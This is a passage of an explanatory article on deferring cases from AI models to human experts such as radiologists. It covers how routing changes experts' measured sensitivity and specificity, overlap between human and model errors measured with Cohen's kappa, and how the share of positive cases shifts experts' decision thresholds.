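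The smear study could have a milder version of this problem. If colposcopy missed 5% of the disease, about 15 of the 176 women with a negative colposcopy at the referral clinic would have had the disease. Correct positive smears from those women would count as false alarms. Reclassifying them would raise the clinic's specificity in the blinded reading from 77% to about 84%, closing nearly half of the gap with routine screening.

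Researchers' choice of test can also link accuracy to prevalence. A larger analysis, covering 6,909 studies, found higher sensitivity and lower specificity where prevalence was higher. A letter in response, *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, objects that those studies covered different tests, conditions and settings. It adds that specificity must be very high where prevalence is low. Otherwise, doctors who screen mostly healthy people would get far more false alarms than true cases, so they have a reason to choose tests and thresholds that produce few false alarms. The analysis compared studies within each meta-analysis, which answers part of the objection, but studies of the same test can still use different thresholds.

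Study design could therefore explain part or even most of the average from the 23 meta-analyses. The reviewers left out case-control studies, which removed one source of error, but incomplete checking of diagnoses and imperfect reference standards could still have affected the result. The *H. pylori* study is stronger evidence that the patients themselves matter, because the same pathologists read both sets of biopsies and the base rates were nearly equal.

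### Sensitivity after a router has selected the patients

A reader's previously measured sensitivity applies to the deferred cases only if, among patients with the disease, the router's decision to defer a case is unrelated to whether the reader would detect the disease. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It would hold if the router chose diseased patients at random, but a useful router rarely does.

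Take 100 patients with a disease, 70 of them with obvious signs and 30 with subtle ones. A radiologist detects 95% of the obvious cases and 60% of the subtle ones, so her overall sensitivity is 84.5%. Now a router correctly settles 60 of the obvious cases and passes her the other 40 patients. If she reads each one as before, her sensitivity is

$$\frac{10\times0.95+30\times0.60}{40}=\frac{27.5}{40}=68.75\%$$

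She looks much worse, but the hospital now detects 87.5 of the 100 cases instead of 84.5.

The size of the change in her sensitivity depends on how the router's decisions line up with her mistakes. Let D equal 1 if the router defers a patient and C equal 1 if the radiologist would detect the disease. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{deferred}}=\text{sensitivity}_{\text{all}}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,D\mid\text{diseased})}{P(D=1\mid\text{diseased})}$$

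The covariance is the share of diseased patients who are both deferred and detected, minus the share expected if deferral and detection were unrelated. In the example, these shares are 27.5% and 0.4 × 84.5% = 33.8%, so the covariance is −6.3 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives a drop of 15.75 points.

Her sensitivity would rise if a router closed only X-rays that look normal. If it wrongly closed 10 of the subtle cases, she would receive 70 obvious and 20 subtle ones and detect 78.5 of those 90, or 87%. The hospital would detect fewer cases than before, even though her sensitivity had improved. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. When two tests tend to miss the same patients, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

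The ideal deferral rule breaks conditional independence by design, since it may send the expert the diseased patients she is especially good at recognising. Her sensitivity on the deferred set could then be higher than it was before deferral.

The same reasoning applies to specificity. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) presents data from Oxford on 1,309 patients with symptoms who each took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The test detects traces of blood. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the second test had a specificity of 91%. Among the 129 of them who had a false alarm on the first test, its specificity was only 51%. It gave 63 of them another false alarm, compared with about 11 expected if the two tests' errors were independent. Repeating one test probably produces more shared errors than pairing software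 with a radiologist. Only 10 patients had cancer, too few to tell much about sensitivity.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) examines trials in which patients have a second test after a negative first one, such as an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. In its main example, mammography detects 69 of 100 cancers, MRI would detect 86, and both miss 9. MRI therefore finds 22 of the 31 cancers that mammography missed, a sensitivity of 71%, but would find 93% of the 69 that mammography detected. Ringham and colleagues based the figure of 9 on a trial in which MRI missed 3 of 33 cancers, all of which mammography had missed, so the 71% is an illustration and not an estimate for real patients.

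Researchers running such a trial might never see a sensitivity as low as 71%. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only when a test raises suspicion, so most of the cancers that both tests miss are never counted. In the model, only a tenth of them are found, so the trial would record about one missed cancer for every 22 detected and report a sensitivity of 96%. A hospital would overestimate its radiologist's sensitivity in the same way if it learned about cancers only when she or the router flagged them.

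When there are no data on the dependence between two tests, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying the full range of possible values. The radiologist in the earlier example misses 15.5 of the 100 diseased patients. If the router defers 40 of the 100, her sensitivity on those 40 could be as low as 61%, if they include all her misses, or as high as 100%, if they include none. If it defers 90, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. The range is therefore widest when the router handles most of the diseased patients itself, and narrowing it requires knowing how often she would miss the disease in the patients it defers.

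## Whether cases that are hard for models are also hard for people

A radiologist's accuracy on deferred X-rays depends heavily on whether the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for her. If they are, the router sends her the X-rays she is most likely to get wrong. Otherwise, she may be nearly as accurate on the deferred X-rays as on all X-rays, and she can correct most of the model's mistakes.

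### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

A model may have low confidence because a case is ambiguous, or because the case is novel and the model lacks the knowledge to judge it. Deferring to a person helps mainly when the model lacks knowledge. On a sharp X-ray, a radiologist may recognise a rare condition that the model never learned, but she can't read a badly blurred X-ray any better than the model can.

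Suppose a router defers 100 X-rays to a radiologist because the model has only 50% confidence on each, and the model is right on half of them. Sixty are blurred, so the radiologist can only guess, and she gets 30 right. The other 40 show rare conditions that she recognises 95% of the time, so she gets 38 right. She gets 68 right in total, compared with the model's 50, and all 18 extra correct answers come from the rare conditions. A router that could distinguish blurred X-rays from unfamiliar ones would gain the same 18 answers by deferring only 40 cases, but it would need more than the confidence score, which is 50% for all 100.

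One remedy is to train several networks and compare their answers. They should all give a probability near 50% on a blurred X-ray, but on an unfamiliar one some may give 90% and others 10%, because little in the training data led them to the same answer. But networks can also share a gap in what they have learned and agree on a wrong answer. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 very different networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All or nearly all of the networks were wrong on 11.5% of the images.

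Further training can show how much of a model's difficulty comes from missing knowledge. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) showed eight people blurred or noisy pictures of animals for a tenth of a second each. People were far more accurate on these pictures than networks trained only on clean ones. Training the networks on distorted pictures as well closed most of the gap, except at the strongest distortions. The pictures had contained enough information, but the networks had not been trained to use it.

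Whether a case is ambiguous also depends on what the decision-maker can observe. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a category as a set of cases that a given decision-maker can't tell apart. Two patients with identical X-rays are in the same category for a model that has only the image, but in different categories for a doctor who has heard their symptoms. If the patients have different diseases, more training on images won't help the model tell them apart, though the doctor may find both cases easy. The reverse can happen when a model detects a difference in the image that the doctor can't see. The paper studies people who hand decisions to machines, but the definition applies equally when machines hand decisions to people.

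### Measuring shared difficulty

If many people and many models have answered the same cases, a researcher can correlate the share of people who got each case right with the share of models that did. A high correlation means that people and models tend to fail on the same cases. With few answers per case, though, luck affects each share and lowers the correlation.

Researchers can allow for this by estimating a noise ceiling, which is roughly how well one half of the people's results predict the other half's. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) used this method on six tests of chart reading. All the vision-language models in the study, which take both images and text as input, fell far short of the noise ceiling on every test.

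Error consistency needs only one answer per case from each side. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define it as the agreement between two decision-makers in being right or wrong, beyond what chance would produce. They measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from social science. Take 1,000 X-rays that a model and a radiologist have both read:

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
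|---|---|---|
| Model right | 790 | 60 |
| Model wrong | 110 | 40 |

The model is right on 85% of these X-rays and the radiologist on 90%. They are both right or both wrong on 830, so the observed agreement is 0.83. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = 0.85\times0.90+0.15\times0.10=0.78$$

Kappa is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess that perfect agreement would give:

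$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.83-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx0.23$$

A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a negative kappa means they tend to fall on different cases. A kappa of 1 means the model and the people fail on exactly the same cases, which is possible only if they are equally accurate. If their accuracies are 85% and 90%, the highest possible kappa is 0.77.

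Even a modest kappa can noticeably lower an expert's accuracy on deferred cases. If a perfect router sent the radiologist exactly the 150 X-rays that the model gets wrong, she would be right on 110 of them, or 73%, well below her usual 90%. If kappa were 0, she would be right on 135, or 90%.

The share of cases that the human gets right and the model gets wrong is the most that deferral could add to the model's accuracy. It follows from kappa and the two accuracies, p_h for the human and p_m for the model:

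$$P(\text{human right, model wrong})=p_h(1-p_m)-\frac{\kappa\,(1-c_{\text{exp}})}{2}$$

When the person and the model have the same accuracy p, this simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − κ). If both are right 80% of the time and kappa is 0.23, a perfect router could add about 12 percentage points of accuracy. If both are right 99% of the time, it could add less than one point with the same kappa. Estimating how useful a person would be therefore requires both accuracies as well as kappa.

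Geirhos and colleagues recommend showing the cases to each person in a different random order, because people's answers can depend slightly on what came before. This is sensible for comparing a person with a network, but it means the resulting kappa excludes any effect that a routed set has on people's behaviour.

### Comparisons on photographs

In an early comparison, *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students classified the 10,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, with six students for each image. Ho-Phuoc sorted the images into seven levels of difficulty by how many of the six students were wrong. All six were right on 7,929 images, and none were right on 29. On average the students were right 93.9% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the best network.

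The best network's error rate was 1.36% on the 7,929 images that every student got right and 9.5% on the rest, so images that were harder for people were also harder for the network. But about 108 of its roughly 304 errors, more than a third, were on the images that every student got right, so people could have corrected many of its mistakes.

The networks did better than the students on the images that students found hard. Ho-Phuoc thought these images were difficult more because students confused similar animals, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses, than because of blur or noise. However, he had sorted the images by the same students' answers, which exaggerates the difference between students and networks on both the easiest and the hardest images. A seventh student would have missed a few of the "easy" images and recognised some of the "impossible" ones.

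Ordinary photographs produce few errors to compare, so Geirhos and colleagues also used altered ones, such as silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people. It was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

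More accurate networks did not make more human-like errors on these pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes. The networks had trained on normal photographs, so their errors probably differ more from people's on altered pictures than they would on everyday images.

Error rates can also hide shared difficulty, because people often get a hard image right if they look at it for long enough. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues therefore measured how long people needed in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). They collected about 200,000 judgments on 4,771 photographs of household objects, showing each photograph for different lengths of time, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. An image's minimum viewing time was the shortest time at which at least half the viewers recognised the object.

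Models were less accurate on the images that took people longer to recognise. But people in the laboratory recognised nearly all of a sample of 200 images when they had ten seconds. People and models therefore found partly the same images difficult, but a person with enough time could have corrected many of the models' errors. A kappa based on the ten-second answers would have shown little of this shared difficulty, because people made few mistakes.

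Half of the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a set of pictures that paid online workers took in their own homes to test image classifiers. Mayo and colleagues found that the two sets were about equally hard for people, but that ObjectNet was much harder by difficulty measures based on models. The models' extra difficulty with ObjectNet seems to come more from a lack of training on similar pictures than from ambiguity in the pictures themselves.

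More recent evidence on timing also suggests some overlap. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) built networks that could spend more processing steps on some images than on others. The networks tended to use more steps on CIFAR-10 images that people took longer to classify, even after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. Both the networks and people were fastest on cars and slowest on deer, although the networks had never trained on human data.

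### Recognising what a network will find hard

People are quite good at predicting where a network will fail. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of ImageNet photographs, one "trivial", meaning that networks consistently classified it correctly, and the other "impossible". People picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%.

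This result is not evidence that people and networks struggle with the same images. A person may name an upside-down chair at once and still suspect that a network would fail, because the chair looks so unusual. Deferring that photograph to her would work well. To find out whether she found it hard, the researchers would have had to ask her to classify it.

A follow-up experiment identified some features that people might have used. Eight people described images from the trivial, intermediate and impossible groups. The networks were right on 61% of the images in which the objects looked normal and 34% of those in which the presentation was very odd. They also did worse when the photograph had no clear main subject or contained many kinds of object.

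Some impossible images may be ambiguous because ImageNet gives each image only one correct label. If a photograph shows a desk, a lamp and a keyboard, a person could easily choose the wrong object too. The pairs also came from the two extremes of difficulty for networks, so people would probably do worse at ranking two images of intermediate difficulty.

For language models, too, actual difficulty can differ from the difficulty people expect. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each question by how often people expected an average person to fail on it. Accuracy still fell as this expected difficulty rose for nearly every model and task.

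However, the models also failed on questions that people considered very easy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. People could have corrected many of the mistakes on easy questions, but a router that deferred only the questions people expect to be hard would not have passed those to them. The models in this study date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones make far fewer errors on questions like these.

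### Newer vision models

Some newer designs do make more human-like errors. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed an existing dataset in which people and models had classified distorted photographs. They grouped 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each reduced human accuracy, to compare errors under conditions that were similarly hard for people.

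Vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors across mild and severe distortions. Higher accuracy did not reliably make a model's errors more human-like. Vision transformers were often more accurate on clear images than convolutional networks, an older design, but their errors under mild distortion were less human-like. One person's mistakes still predicted another person's better than almost any model's did.

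The same study suggests when errors come from ambiguity rather than missing knowledge. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong answer, so the images were misleading. Under severe distortion, mistakes varied more from person to person, so a second opinion might help. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people were not detectably better than chance, so deferring such an image would take up a person's time with no benefit.

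*LAION-C* (2025) introduced a newer set of distorted images for testing models trained on huge collections from the web, and found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and a range of vision models. These are higher than the 0.07 that Geirhos and colleagues found, but the images are different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the overlap has grown. Even at a kappa of 0.45, if a person and a model were each right 80% of the time, a perfect router between them could raise accuracy by almost nine points.

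The kinds of error that models make have also changed. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared image-description models from across a decade and found that recent ones made fewer errors of every type it counted, including missed, misidentified and invented objects. Only one type remained significant, and it suggested that the models sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. People may be good at catching such errors, but the study compared descriptions and did not test passing cases to people.

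### Medical exam questions

Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, compared 13 models with students on exams from 2019 to 2024. Students take the first exam after two years of medical school and the second after five. On text-only questions, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 for the first exam and 0.33 for the second. Human and AI accuracy were also only weakly correlated in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

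The researchers called a question hard for students if at most 30% of them answered it correctly, and hard for models if at least two of the top models got it wrong. In the first exam, 128 of the 3,227 text-only questions were hard for students and 93 were hard for models, but only 12 were hard for both, compared with about 4 expected by chance. In the second exam, 40 of 3,244 questions were hard for both, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.08 for each exam when calculated from whether questions were hard or not hard, instead of whether answers were right or wrong.

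That small overlap might suggest that students could help the models a great deal. The accuracies on the hard questions, for the strongest model and for GLM-5, a model that anyone can download and run, show that this depends on the model:

| Text-only questions | Students | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exam, hard for students | 22% | 98% | 97% |
| First exam, hard for models | 56% | 89% | 75% |
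| Second exam, hard for students | 19% | 98% | 93% |
| Second exam, hard for models | 63% | 89% | 52% |

Gemini scored far higher than the average student even on the questions that were hard for models. Students did better than GLM-5 on the 323 hard questions in the second exam, so a router could have raised accuracy by sending those questions to students instead of GLM-5. But the questions were selected based on the top models' mistakes, which makes the models look weaker on them and probably inflates the students' advantage over GLM-5.

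Gemini answered 98.86% of the text-only questions in the second exam correctly, so even a human expert who never made a mistake could have raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. The comparison was with students on a licensing exam, so it doesn't show how much an experienced doctor could improve on the model's accuracy in a hospital.

Images made a much larger difference to the models than to the students. On the first exam, the students' error rate was 1.24 times as high on questions with images as on text-only questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was 23.5 times as high, because its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 82.5%. The ratio is so large partly because Claude rarely failed on text. On the image questions, the students averaged 64%, which was lower than Claude's accuracy but higher than Mistral Large 3's 46%. People could therefore have improved a lot on Mistral's answers to the image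 questions, which were harder for it than the text-only ones.

Cirkel and colleagues also asked five language models to describe samples of the questions that were hard only for models or only for students. In the second exam, the questions hard only for models mostly involved choosing the next step in a realistic clinical situation, sometimes with a legal or administrative element. The questions hard only for students mostly tested recognition of specific patterns and recall of narrow facts. These descriptions are only suggestive, since no human raters checked them.

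The researchers did not tell the models that the questions came from German exams, and this may have made questions about rules and guidelines harder for them. If so, it would have been easier to supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt than to defer the questions to a doctor.

### How the deferred set changes as models improve

Better training can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it can't recover information that a blurred image doesn't contain. As a model improves, a larger share of the cases it remains uncertain about may therefore be ambiguous. In the example of 100 deferred X-rays, the radiologist was right on 68, because she recognised most of the 40 rare conditions. Suppose a better model handles 30 of those 40 confidently and correctly, so the router defers only 70 X-rays, 60 blurred and 10 showing rare conditions. If her accuracy stays at 50% on the blurred images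 and 95% on the rare conditions, she gets 30 + 9.5 = 39.5 right on average, or 56%.

Her measured accuracy has fallen by about 12 points because the mix of cases she sees has changed, although the hospital as a whole makes fewer mistakes. Her contribution has also fallen, from 18 extra correct answers to 4.5. To add much more, she would need information that the image lacks, such as the patient's symptoms or a second, sharper X-ray.

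## How the share of positive cases moves people's decision thresholds

Real experts often judge a case differently depending on what other cases they see, unlike the radiologist in most of the examples so far. When positive cases become rarer, people usually demand more evidence before calling a case positive, so they miss a larger share of the positives. When positives become more common, people usually demand less evidence and raise more false alarms. A router that changes the base rate can therefore have a behavioural effect, changing how an expert judges the same case. Some of this change is sensible, because the best threshold depends on the base rate.

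### The best threshold

Signal detection theory, which d′ comes from, represents the evidence in each case as a single number, e. The values of e form two bell curves of equal width, one centred on 0 for negative cases and the other on d′ for positive cases. The reader's threshold is a value of e.

The likelihood ratio, LR(e), is how many times likelier that evidence is to come from a positive case than from a negative one. As with a test result, multiplying it by the odds before anyone looks at the case, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that the case is positive. Calling the case positive is the cheaper choice, on average, when those odds are at least as high as the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The reader should therefore call it positive when

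$$LR(e)\;\geq\;\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

On the evidence scale, this puts the best threshold at

$$t=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{\ln\beta}{d'}$$

The table describes a radiologist with a d′ of 2 for whom misses and false alarms are equally bad. It shows her results with the best threshold for each base rate, and the errors she would make if she kept the threshold that is best for a base rate of 50%.

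| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors per 1,000 X-rays | Errors with the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 159 | 159 |
| 10% | 46% | 98% | 70 | 159 |
| 1% | 10% | 99.95% | 9.5 | 159 |

When 10% of X-rays are positive, a reader who has moved her threshold misses more than half of the positives but makes fewer than half as many errors as she would with her old threshold. When 1% are positive, she makes only slightly fewer errors than the 10 per 1,000 she would make by calling every X-ray negative.

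A missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall, so no hospital would want a radiologist to miss 90% of cancers. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 10% base rate again gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. At a 1% base rate, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad to give the same result. If this ratio stays fixed, the best threshold rises as positives become rarer, so a higher miss rate on rare positives is not in itself a sign of bad judgement.

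### How far routing should move the threshold

The right shift in the radiologist's threshold after routing depends on whether the router's decision reflects information she can't see for herself. In the breast screening example, closing the clearly normal screens raised the base rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, which multiplied the odds of cancer by 3.2. If the software relied on something unrelated to the image, such as a genetic test, the odds that a given shadow is cancer would be 3.2 times as high on a deferred screen as before routing. If the radiologist's old threshold was the best one for the whole programme, she should then lower it, which would raise her sensitivity from 85% to 93% and reduce her specificity from 95% to 89%.

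Suppose instead that the software relied on exactly the same signs in the image as she does. The base rate rises just as much, but only because the screens without suspicious signs are gone. A given shadow is as likely to be cancer as before, so she should keep her old threshold. In the formula, removing the clearly normal screens multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.2 but divides the likelihood ratio of every remaining screen by 3.2, so the two changes cancel out.

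Software that reads the same images probably relies on much of the same evidence as the radiologist, so the correct shift in the radiologist's threshold is usually smaller than the new base rate alone would suggest. A radiologist who adjusted only for the base rate would raise too many false alarms.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in which untrained people searched cluttered pictures for tools. The pictures imitated the overlapping shapes in medical and luggage X-rays (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection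 to find low prevalence cancers*). False alarms fell as targets became rarer, which is consistent with people raising their thresholds.

These people may have raised their thresholds less than the formula justifies. If they made false alarms as often as misses at the 50% base rate and considered both equally bad, the best thresholds would have produced miss rates of 23% at a 10% base rate and 53% at a 1% base rate.

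In later experiments, Wolfe's group tested very common targets and the effect reversed, with people missing fewer targets and raising more false alarms. This direction is more relevant to many deferred sets, since routers often raise the share of positive cases.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some items may have been harder to see than others. Still, a radiologist could become worse at noticing one rare kind of tumour even if the overall share of cancers on her list stayed the same.

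Thresholds explain only some of these misses. Kunar describes a model by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert in which people searching for rare targets also stop looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. Someone who never looks at a target has no evidence to compare with a threshold, so such misses could also lower measured discriminability.

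### The same mammograms in routine work and in an enriched set

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether specialists show the prevalence effect in their real work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Fifty showed a visible cancer, and 50 came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The insertions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

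Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the mammograms in this session showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the enriched session. The false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the enriched session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in routine work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The signs of cancer were therefore visible in all 15 mammograms.

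Besides the base rate, the two settings differed in the consequences of errors. In the laboratory, a false alarm didn't send a healthy woman for more tests, and a miss didn't leave a cancer untreated. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the radiologists weighed false alarms against misses. If they worried less about false alarms in the laboratory, the formula would predict a lower threshold there even at the same base rate.

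A separate study makes it less likely that the laboratory itself improved their performance. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, and found that they did better in the clinic.

Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the errors in screening, but lowering the threshold to remove those errors would produce many more false alarms. Among 1,000 women, three of whom have cancer, the change that Evans and colleagues measured would add about half a detected cancer and about 70 recalls of healthy women. That is about 130 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, although the estimate is rough because the study had only 50 healthy mammograms.

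*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used more mammograms but a less closely matched comparison. It took 758 screening mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and compared the hospital's original decisions, made between 2010 and 2013, with new readings by three other radiologists. Both times, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed it and made the final decision.

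| | Original screening | Enriched set, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% |

The new readers had not been told the share of cancers, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that it was high and unconsciously lowered their thresholds. The changes in sensitivity and specificity fit this explanation, though the size of the drop in specificity suggests that something else changed too.

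The original figures imply a d′ of about 2.4, and the new ones imply 1.3. If the radiologists had only lowered their threshold, keeping d′ at 2.4, their specificity at 81% sensitivity would have been about 94%, but it was 67%. The new readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and no information about symptoms or past biopsies, all of which would have helped them recognise harmless findings. They were also different people, working in a study with no patients at risk.

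The d′ formula may exaggerate the fall. It assumes that evidence varies equally among women with and without cancer, but cancers range from obvious to nearly invisible. If evidence varied almost three times as widely among women with cancer as among those without, a change of threshold alone could explain both pairs of figures. One pair of figures from each setting is not enough to show how much of the change was in the threshold.

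The base rate of 50% was also far higher than a router would normally produce in screening. Going from 0.6% to 50% multiplies the odds of cancer by 166, while the router in the breast screening example multiplied them by 3.2. The best threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the router's change would justify less than a quarter as large a shift in the threshold, even if its evidence were unrelated to the radiologist's. The 31-point fall in specificity is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a routed list.

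### Whether thresholds or discriminability changed

A better test is to ask readers how confident they are that each case is positive, instead of only whether it is positive. Researchers can then calculate a reader's AUC, the probability that she rates a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A change of threshold doesn't affect how she ranks the cases, so her AUC stays the same.

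Evans and colleagues describe a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur's group that found no change in AUC when the base rate changed. A reader can keep the same AUC and still miss many more cases, so this result doesn't contradict the prevalence effect. In the example with a d′ of 2, the AUC is 0.92 at every base rate, while sensitivity falls from 84% to 10%. Gur's group reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with the base rate, as they would if the radiologists' thresholds had moved.

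*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low base rate of targets (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). People were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, and their threshold changed by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discriminability was only 0.13 standard deviations higher at the medium base rate (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Larger differences in the base rate produced larger changes in threshold. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

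The true average shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers are more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications didn't report enough data.

The shift in people's thresholds was about one standard deviation larger when they learned after every case whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. Radiologists rarely find out immediately, and sometimes never do, so many laboratory experiments probably overstate how far radiologists' thresholds would move. Without feedback, people who haven't been told the base rate sometimes keep the same threshold or shift it in the opposite direction.

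The mammogram studies don't settle whether discriminability changes too. The figures from Evans and colleagues imply a d′ of 1.4 in routine work and 1.8 in the enriched session. But each mammogram was read only once in routine work, and the 95% interval for the routine d′ runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the Swedish study, d′ was lower in the enriched set. It would be odd for the base rate to improve radiologists' discriminability in one study and reduce it in the other, so the other differences between settings are a more likely explanation.

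In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer in 47 chest X-rays. The researchers used the patients' clinical histories to change how common the radiologists expected abnormalities to be. When the radiologists expected more abnormalities, they called too many X-rays abnormal. Because they all read the same X-rays, differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms.

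People's thresholds could shift because they answer differently or because the image looks different to them. In slides on a study of blood-cell images, Trueblood (2019) reports that the base rate changed people's thresholds but not their discriminability. Her group then fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until the person reaches a decision. In novices, the base rate seemed to create a bias towards one answer. In experts, it seemed to change how they perceived the images, so that evidence built up faster towards the more common answer. If that is right, telling an expert to be less willing to say "abnormal" may not be enough, because the image may look more abnormal to her. This conclusion depends on the model, because the answers alone would show a change of threshold in both groups.

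There is strong evidence that thresholds move with the base rate in the laboratory, and fairly good evidence that radiologists' thresholds do too. The evidence is much weaker on how far a radiologist's threshold would move under a real router. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the threshold moved by about 0.4 standard deviations, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Under the best-threshold formula, the same change in base rate would justify a shift of almost 3 standard deviations if misses and false alarms mattered as much as before, so the formula would have greatly overestimated how far these radiologists' thresholds moved.

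### Attempts to counter the shift

Most attempts to counter the shift have tried to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People detected more of the rare targets only when the group added short bursts of cases with many targets and told people whether they had been right.

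*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people looked for weapons in 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained one. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra X-rays, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback only on those. The bursts removed the rise in misses that occurs when weapons are rare, but false alarms on the ordinary X-rays increased and d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, with cytologists and baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved d′. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases.

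Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by scattering extra positive cases throughout the task. In their more realistic experiment, students searched noisy images for fuzzy-edged discs that stood in for tumours. The discs appeared in 4% of the test images. The researchers added images that all contained a disc, which raised the overall share of images with discs to 44%, and told the students about the addition.

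To keep the workload equal, Chen and Howe compared one student reading each test image plus the added images with two students reading each test image. With the added images, the students probably found more discs, but their false-alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, and d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added images, because it also changed the number of students reading each test image.

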